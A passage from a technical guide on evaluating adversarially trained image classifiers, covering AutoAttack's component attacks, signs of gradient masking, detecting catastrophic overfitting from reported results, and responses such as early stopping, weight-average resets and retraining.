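Here z_y is the score of the correct class and z_t that of the target, while z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. If the correct class scores 9, the target 7 and the next two classes 4 and 2, the loss is −2/6 ≈ −0.33. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/600, the same loss. The attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10.

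**FAB-T** searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, then checks whether that change fits within the budget. It also runs against nine target classes. It uses gradients of the scores, so it can succeed where the loss gradient is useless. It should work well on collapsed networks because their adversarial examples often lie well inside the budget.

**Square Attack** does not use gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of each image and keeps those that move the model's scores towards a wrong answer. It can expose a model whose gradients are useless, but it is usually weaker than the other attacks when the gradients are useful.

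The table shows how each part did on four of the models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 or very close to it. The four are the model of Atzmon and colleagues, a random-start FGSM model from Wong and colleagues, and defences by Chan and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues.

| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 83.3% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 53.3% | 43.2% |
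| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

APGD-CE hardly affected the Atzmon model, and FAB-T did not fool the Xiao model on any image. The outputs of the Xiao model jump abruptly as the image changes, so its gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples, and random search works best. Against the Chan model, however, random search left accuracy at 71.4%, while APGD-T reduced it to 0.5%.

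AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models without random components, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten points. APGD-T was the most reliable of AutoAttack's four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of them, whereas APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind.

On healthy single-step models, the last two attacks, FAB-T and Square, add very little. For the model of Wong and colleagues, all four attacks fooled only one more image out of 10,000 than APGD-T alone. Pan found that the results of the two APGD attacks and the full set differed by at most 0.02 points. Running only the two APGD attacks takes about a quarter of the computation, so they make a good quick check. A final result should still use all four, because FAB-T and Square matter most when something is wrong with the gradients.

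AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. When Croce and Hein ran a longer Square Attack on the Xiao model, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, compared with 18.5% under standard AutoAttack. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Models that use randomness when classifying, for instance by adding noise to each image, need a modified version of AutoAttack that averages over many gradient computations.

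### Constraint relaxation as a second check

The constraint-relaxation attack (CR), developed by a different group, lets the search temporarily go beyond the budget (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*). Ordinary PGD clips every step back into the budget, so it can get stuck at the edge, whereas CR can cross the edge and return at a different point. CR is also meant to save time, since testing two recent models took about 115 and 177 hours on one graphics card.

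CR and AutoAttack usually agree. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, their average results on CIFAR-10 differ by less than 0.2 points for 20 of the 21 methods. The exception is ELLE, at 32.5% under AutoAttack and 39.8% under CR. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack is also stronger against NuAT (14.4%, compared with 17.7% for CR), but CR is slightly stronger against ordinary PGD training (20.8%, compared with 21.4% for AutoAttack). CR is therefore useful for confirming an AutoAttack result, but it can miss much of a failure that AutoAttack detects.

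### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a model's gradients are misleading the attack:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
- A black-box attack, which does not use the model's gradients, succeeds more often than one that does.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
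- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Checking whether FGSM succeeds more often than PGD will not reveal typical catastrophic overfitting. PGD normally fools a network more often than FGSM does, and in a collapsed network the gap is much larger.

The other signs are more useful, but the tester has to apply them to each attack separately. In the collapsed models of Kim and colleagues, accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM and 80.8% on adversarial images made with another network. Those images were made without using the model under test, yet they lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, so the model's gradients were a poor guide for FGSM. PGD-50 could still use the gradients effectively, and it made the models misclassify nearly every image.

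A test with a very large budget is easy to interpret. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model must give one answer for that grey image, and each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the test set, so true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. If accuracy under PGD is 30% at this budget, the attack is failing, either because the gradients are misleading or because of a bug.

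How black-box attacks normally compare with gradient attacks depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack is normally much weaker than APGD-T, by about nine points on the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues and ten on the random-start model of Wong and colleagues. A lead for Square Attack on such data would be a clear warning. But on MNIST, it matched or beat every other part of AutoAttack on all nine models that Croce and Hein tested, including the PGD-trained one, so a lead of two or three points there is normal.

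The step size that works best can also be a sign of gradient masking. Croce and Hein ran PGD with steps of 0.1, 0.25 and 2 times the perturbation budget. The attack was much weaker with the largest step on most models. They suspect masking in the few models where that step worked best, because PGD with such long steps behaves much like a random search.

### Collapsed models that passed a test

The transfer attack on the models of Kim and colleagues shows how little a high score can mean. They ran PGD-50 against a large network trained only on clean images, then gave the resulting images to the models they were testing:

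| Training | Clean | Transfer attack | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM, collapsed | 84.5% | 80.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 83.8% | 40.5% | 39.4% |

The two kinds of model had transfer scores three points apart, although one had no robustness and the other had 39%. That difference is well within the variation between collapsed runs, whose transfer scores had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Perturbations made for an ordinary network did little harm to either kind.

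A robust network with the same architecture, such as one trained by the same method with a different seed, would probably be a better source of transfer images. Even then, the test is informative only if the transferred images fool the model more often than PGD does, which shows that PGD is missing adversarial examples. If they rarely fool the model, the images may be poorly suited to attacking it.

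The collapsed FGSM-MEP model of Zhao and colleagues that still looked slightly robust under PGD-10 shows why the final test needs several numbers of steps. The table compares it with the best checkpoint of the same run, trained at 16/255:

| Attack | Best checkpoint | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.83% | 88.07% |
| FGSM | 25.69% | 80.03% |
| PGD-10 | 23.09% | 11.40% |
| PGD-20 | 21.67% | 6.75% |
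| PGD-50 | 21.49% | 3.74% |
| AutoAttack | 18.78% | 0.08% |

The final model has almost no robustness, but this is hard to tell from its 11.40% accuracy under PGD-10 because even models that work have low robust accuracy at this budget. Going from 10 to 50 steps removed two thirds of the final model's accuracy but only 7% of the best checkpoint's. Under AutoAttack, the final model correctly classified 8 of the 10,000 test images. A second architecture gave almost the same results, with accuracy falling from 11.17% under PGD-10 to 0.01% under AutoAttack.

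Two of Pan's collapsed models passed validation. One of them could be detected by the low cosine between its FGSM and PGD perturbations, which was 0.055. Pan suggests multiplying validation accuracy by this cosine when choosing a checkpoint. This model would score 43.2 × 0.055 ≈ 2.4, while a model with the same accuracy and a healthy cosine of 0.8 would score about 35. The collapsed model's AutoAttack accuracy is 7.5% in Pan's text and 15.1% in a table, for what appears to be the same run. Both figures are far below its validation accuracy of 43.2%.

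The cosine would not have helped with the other model, where it was a healthy 0.854. That model had 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images, but on test images it had only 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Another seed of the same method had almost the same test accuracies, 24.6% under PGD-50 and 7.5% under AutoAttack.

The comparison changes both the images and the number of attack steps, so it does not establish Pan's explanation that the network memorised the validation distribution. The validation images were also held out of training, so it isn't obvious how the network could have memorised them. Pan gives no PGD-10 accuracy on test images for this model. If it was also near 59%, the problem was that ten steps were too few, not the validation images. Running PGD-50 on the validation images would help settle the question, and a trainer who finds a similar gap should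 run this check before attributing the gap to the data.

AutoAttack showed that none of these models was robust, but a score near zero is not enough to tell whether a model collapsed or never became robust. FGSM accuracy helps distinguish the two cases, because it is usually high after a collapse and low in a network that never had adversarial training.

### How an average hides a collapse

Researchers usually report a mean and standard deviation over a few seeds. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the ELLE method has a mean accuracy of 47.19% on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50, slightly above the 46.31% of ordinary PGD training. Its standard deviation of 8.82 points suggests some instability but not a severe failure. Under AutoAttack, its mean accuracy falls to 32.46% and the standard deviation rises to 25.27 points.

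Pan and Yao's tables do not list the three runs separately, but the mean and standard deviation reveal a lot. If two runs score a and the third scores b, then

mean = (2a + b) / 3

standard deviation = |a − b| / √3

For AutoAttack, |a − b| = 25.27 × √3 ≈ 43.8. Two runs at 47.1% and one at 3.3% would give the reported mean and standard deviation. The two better runs may have differed, but if no run scored above 51%, roughly the best average of any method in the benchmark, the worst run must still have scored between 3.3% and 3.7%.

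The same calculation for the other attacks gives a consistent picture:

| Attack | Reported result | Two runs near | Third run near |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46% | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-20 | 48.89 ± 5.98% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| CR | 39.77 ± 12.77% | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 47.1% | 3.3% |

The two good runs look healthy. Their accuracy barely changes with more PGD steps and is about five points lower under AutoAttack, and CR agrees with AutoAttack. The bad run's accuracy falls with every stronger attack. Its 37.0% under PGD-50 would not look alarming by itself, since plain FGSM training scores 42.5% in the same benchmark. These figures are reconstructions, but no plausible set of three runs gives this mean and standard deviation without a collapse. Anyone who relies on the figures should check them against the individual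 results that Pan and Yao released.

The number of runs also matters. Pan reports 8.74 ± 11.65% under AutoAttack on Tiny ImageNet for N-AAER, a method based on the abnormal-example work of Lin and colleagues. If there were three runs, one would have to score about 22%, higher than the average of any method in that table. Two runs at 0.5% and 17.0% would also give these figures and seem more likely, but in either case no model scored close to 8.74%.

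Listing every run avoids this guesswork. Pan reports that the CIFAR-10 models trained with the safeguard scored 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61% and 50.60% under AutoAttack, so readers can see that none of them collapsed.

### What to report

A report on a finished model should include:

- whether the tested weights are the current or averaged ones, which epoch they come from, and which images and attack the trainer used to choose them
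- the budget in original pixel units and the numerical precision of the test
- clean and FGSM accuracy on the same test images
- PGD accuracy for at least two numbers of steps, with the step size and number of restarts
- the result of each part of AutoAttack as well as the combined result, and the number of images tested
- the result of one attack from outside AutoAttack, such as CR or a longer gradient-free attack
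- the source model for any transfer attack, and how its owner trained it
- the share of images that survived every attack, since this is the tightest upper limit on robustness
- the result of every seed, including those that collapsed

The last table is for reading the results together. The point differences apply to CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Results | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
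| FGSM accuracy high, PGD-50 and AutoAttack near zero | Catastrophic overfitting | Nothing more is needed to reject the model |
| FGSM, PGD-50 and AutoAttack all near zero | The model probably never became robust | Whether training used the attacked images |
| PGD accuracy keeps falling as steps increase | The shorter attacks are missing adversarial examples | AutoAttack |
| PGD-50 looks normal, AutoAttack near zero | A collapse with masked gradients | Which part of AutoAttack succeeded |
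| AutoAttack more than 6 points below PGD-50 but well above zero | PGD overstates the robustness, or an average includes a collapsed run | Each seed separately |
| PGD accuracy high on validation images, low on test images | A weaker validation attack or unreliable validation images | The same attack on both sets |
| Square or transfer attack beats PGD | Masked gradients or a bug in PGD | A longer gradient-free attack and a budget of 128/255 |
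| AutoAttack accuracy above PGD-50 accuracy | Different images or settings, or a misprint | Both attacks again on the same images |
| High accuracy under a transfer attack, no other results | No conclusion about robustness | PGD-50, then AutoAttack |
| Normal differences between all attacks, on every seed | No sign of a collapse | Nothing, unless the settings change |

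## Stopping, rolling back or retraining after an alarm

After a confirmed alarm, the trainer can keep an earlier checkpoint, switch to a stronger attack, reset the weights to their running average, or start again with another method. Resuming from a healthy checkpoint without changing anything is unlikely to help. In Pan's experiments, the same random numbers led to the same run, so a replay should collapse at the same point.

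### Early stopping

The simplest response is to end the run and keep the last checkpoint from before the collapse. Wong and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM, full run | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Plain FGSM, early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step of 16/255, full run | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
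| Random start, step of 16/255, early stopping | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| Random start, step of 10/255, full run without a collapse | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |

Early stopping preserved most of the robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 14 to 15 points. Much of this loss probably came from stopping while the learning rate was high, since networks usually improve a good deal as it falls. Judging by the training times, the plain FGSM runs stopped around epoch 19 of 30, when the learning rate was still above half its maximum.

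The 25 collapsed runs in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* fit this explanation. Those that collapsed before the learning rate dropped at epoch 50 had a lower best accuracy before collapse than ordinary 30-epoch runs, while those that collapsed later had a higher one. A checkpoint saved after a drop in the learning rate is therefore much more useful than one saved before it.

Early stopping also leaves robust accuracy well below that of PGD training at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start FGSM with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training under the same stopping rule. The loss of clean accuracy can also be larger. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments at 16/255, the best random-start checkpoint had 54.7% clean accuracy, compared with 73.6% when a training penalty prevented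 the collapse.

AutoAttack shows a similar gap at the usual budget of 8/255. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* reports 37.7% for the best random-start checkpoint and 48.8% for PGD training. Early stopping gives a usable model, though rarely a good one, when there is no time for anything else.

### Choosing the checkpoint to keep

Keeping the best checkpoint works only if the attack used to choose it can still find adversarial examples. Otherwise, the checkpoint with the highest score may be the one on which the attack fails most often, rather than the most robust one. Even with 100 checkpoints to choose from, one misleadingly high score is enough to get the wrong one selected.

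Suppose a run leaves these three checkpoints, with invented figures:

| Epoch | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48% | 43% |
| 75 | 50% | 45% |
| 90 | 53% | 4% |

Choosing a checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy keeps epoch 90, the only model without robustness. FGSM or a three-step attack would be a worse guide, since accuracy under either can rise during a collapse. Choosing by PGD-10 did keep a collapsed model in two of Pan's unprotected runs.

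It is safer to pick three or four checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy, including at least one from well before any suspicious change, and run AutoAttack's two APGD attacks on each. With 200 validation images, each checkpoint takes at most as much computation as two epochs of FGSM training. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is too large to separate epochs 60 and 75 in the example but easily small enough to reject epoch 90.

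### Switching to a multi-step attack

A trainer who wants to continue the run can strengthen the training attack until robustness returns. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* automates this by replacing random-start FGSM with ten-step PGD for the next 20 batches after each ten-point alarm.

Each switch adds about 180 forward-backward passes, or about a quarter of an FGSM epoch. Occasional switches cost little, and they let random-start FGSM run for long enough to benefit from a better learning rate schedule. The paper's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with five runs per method, were:

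| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM, 30 epochs | 83.4% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Long run with switches to PGD | 83.5% | 48.4% | 28 |
| The same, with PGD from epoch 70 | 83.2% | 53.1% | 41 |
| PGD throughout | 83.4% | 51.7% | 166 |

The run in the third row needs no alarm because it switches to PGD at a planned point, shortly before the learning rate falls. Early stopping ends the run at epoch 78, so the slower PGD stage lasts less than ten epochs. On a larger network, the same plan reached 55.1% in 238 minutes, while PGD throughout reached 54.1% in 998 minutes.

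The recovery seems to be real. The paper tested a model immediately after PGD had restored it and found accuracy of 40.2% under PGD-10, 39.4% under PGD-50 with ten restarts and 38.7% under FAB. But these experiments date from 2020 and omit the full AutoAttack, so the comparison with PGD training may be too favourable.

Wang and colleagues build the recovery into the training attack itself. Their method, FGSM-PCO, mixes the attacked image from the previous epoch with a new one:

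training image = λ × (previous attacked image) + (1 − λ) × (new attacked image)

Here λ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class on an image attacked with the current step, and this new image makes up 1 − λ of the mixture. Its share is 70% if the attack still works and λ is 0.3, but only 5% if the attack has stopped working and λ is 0.95, in which case training relies mostly on the older image. Robustness returned when Wang and colleagues switched to FGSM-PCO after plain FGSM collapsed at epoch 16 on CIFAR-10, and again when they switched after another fast method collapsed at epoch 50 on Tiny ImageNet.

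### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's response uses the running average of the weights, which many training scripts already keep. After every batch, the script updates the average w̄ from the current weights w:

w̄ ← 0.9995 × w̄ + 0.0005 × w

The most recent n batches make up a share 1 − 0.9995ⁿ of this average, which is 4% for the 75 batches in which most of Pan's recorded collapse took place and 17% for a whole epoch of 383 batches. The average therefore changes little during the collapse, but it gradually takes in the collapsed weights if training continues.

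When the shortfall in validation accuracy exceeds eight points, Pan's procedure replaces the current weights with the averaged weights and continues training. It waits at least three epochs between resets because the restored model usually starts below the old peak and would otherwise trigger another reset immediately. It stops after five resets because by then the average is probably getting worse.

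Three of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs never needed a reset. The fourth began to collapse at epoch 19. The eight-point threshold triggered a reset at the end of that epoch, and the final model scored 50.61% under AutoAttack. Raising the threshold to ten points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the final model scored 7.94%.

Pan attributes the second result to the weight average already including too much of the collapse. A one-epoch delay does not always ruin the average. In 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, the average went at least six epochs without collapsing after the current weights did. Delay is riskier on CIFAR-100, where the average also collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check, between 1 and 29 epochs after the current weights.

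Other tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that the benefit comes from the reset, whatever triggers it. A reset at epoch 18 without an alarm gave 49.99% on the same seed, although choosing that epoch required knowing when the run would collapse. When Pan changed only the training loss after an alarm and not the weights, the model ended at 7.05%. Pulling the weights gently towards the average throughout training worked in four of five runs, but a pull two and a half times as strong ruined the one run that used it.

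The procedure does little for plain FGSM. With it, FGSM reached 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point above the best checkpoints of ordinary FGSM runs in the benchmark. Without a limit on resets, the procedure reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to plain FGSM pushing the weights steadily in one direction, so that their average follows. Pan's training method adds penalties that keep the outputs on clean and attacked images close, and its weight average stays robust for longer.

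Before resetting the model to the averaged weights, the trainer should recompute the batch normalisation statistics for those weights and then test the averaged model with PGD. If it has lost its robustness too, an older checkpoint is the better starting point.

### Repairing a network that has already collapsed

If only collapsed weights remain, Zhao and colleagues' repair, one epoch of training on clean images, can make the network usable again. When they resumed random-start FGSM training at 16/255 after the repair, all three runs finished robust, with average accuracy of 21.8% under PGD-50 and 15.1% under AutoAttack. The best checkpoint of the unrepaired method reached only 12.6% under AutoAttack.

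Repair requires retraining the whole network. When Zhao and colleagues retrained only the early layers, all three runs collapsed again. Monitoring has to continue after a successful repair because the network may collapse again. The repaired network's robustness is also low in absolute terms, so starting a new run is usually better if there is enough compute for one.

### Retraining with another method

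Retraining makes most sense when the collapse comes early or the method has collapsed on several seeds. The table compares a few candidate methods at 8/255. All figures except those for Pan's method come from Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark. FGSM-RS-CS adds a constraint to random-start FGSM that smooths its convergence.

| Method | Time on CIFAR-10 (seconds) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny ImageNet |
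|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 | 48.6% | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| LIET | 2,605 | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method with resets | About 3,800 | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| PGD | 6,954 | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 7,027 | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

LIET is a good first choice. It scores within half a point of PGD with averaged weights on all three datasets and takes about 40% of the time or less. FGSM-RS-CS cuts training time by another 30% on CIFAR-10 but scores 1.4 points lower. Pan's method has the highest scores among the fast methods, but it beats LIET by only about half a point and takes roughly 45% longer. GradAlign's training time is hard to justify, since it took longer than PGD training on Tiny ImageNet.

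A method designed to prevent collapse can still collapse in a harder setting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained successfully with GradAlign at 16/255, but it ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs at that budget. Wang and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, ten times with each method. GradAlign collapsed in nine runs and FGSM-PCO in none. However, avoiding collapse does not guarantee good robustness. In the benchmark, FGSM-PCO scored only 20.0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 11.2% on Tiny ImageNet, below ordinary PGD training on both.

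The choice between restarting and finishing with PGD depends on how many epochs remain. In the benchmark, an epoch of PGD takes about 70 seconds and a full run of LIET takes 2,605 seconds, so the two options take about the same time when 37 epochs remain. After an alarm at epoch 70 of 100, finishing with PGD from a checkpoint that has not overfitted takes about 2,100 seconds, which is faster than restarting. After an alarm at epoch 20, it takes about 5,600 seconds, more than twice as long as a new LIET run.

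### Choosing a response

The table assumes that a stronger attack has confirmed the alarm. Whatever model the trainer keeps still needs the full final test.

| Time of detection | Weights available | Compute left | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an epoch of the collapse | Averaged weights that are still robust under PGD | Enough to finish the run | Reset to the average and continue; change method if the alarm returns |
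| Within an epoch of the collapse | A healthy checkpoint but no robust average | Enough for some PGD training | Return to the checkpoint and use PGD, at least until robustness is stable |
| In the first half of the run | Any | Enough for a new run | Restart with a method such as LIET |
| Late in the run | A healthy checkpoint | Enough to finish with PGD | Return to the checkpoint and finish with PGD |
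| Late in the run | A healthy checkpoint from after the learning rate fell | Almost none | Stop and keep that checkpoint |
| Late in the run | Only healthy checkpoints from before the learning rate fell | Almost none | Stop and keep the best one, but expect low clean accuracy |
| After the run | Checkpoints from many epochs | Enough for a few tests | Shortlist by PGD-10 and choose with the APGD attacks |
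| After the run | Only the collapsed weights | Enough for a new run | Restart with another method |
| After the run | Only the collapsed weights | Enough for some further epochs | Train on clean images for one epoch, then use PGD |
| After the run | Only the collapsed weights | None | Reject the model |
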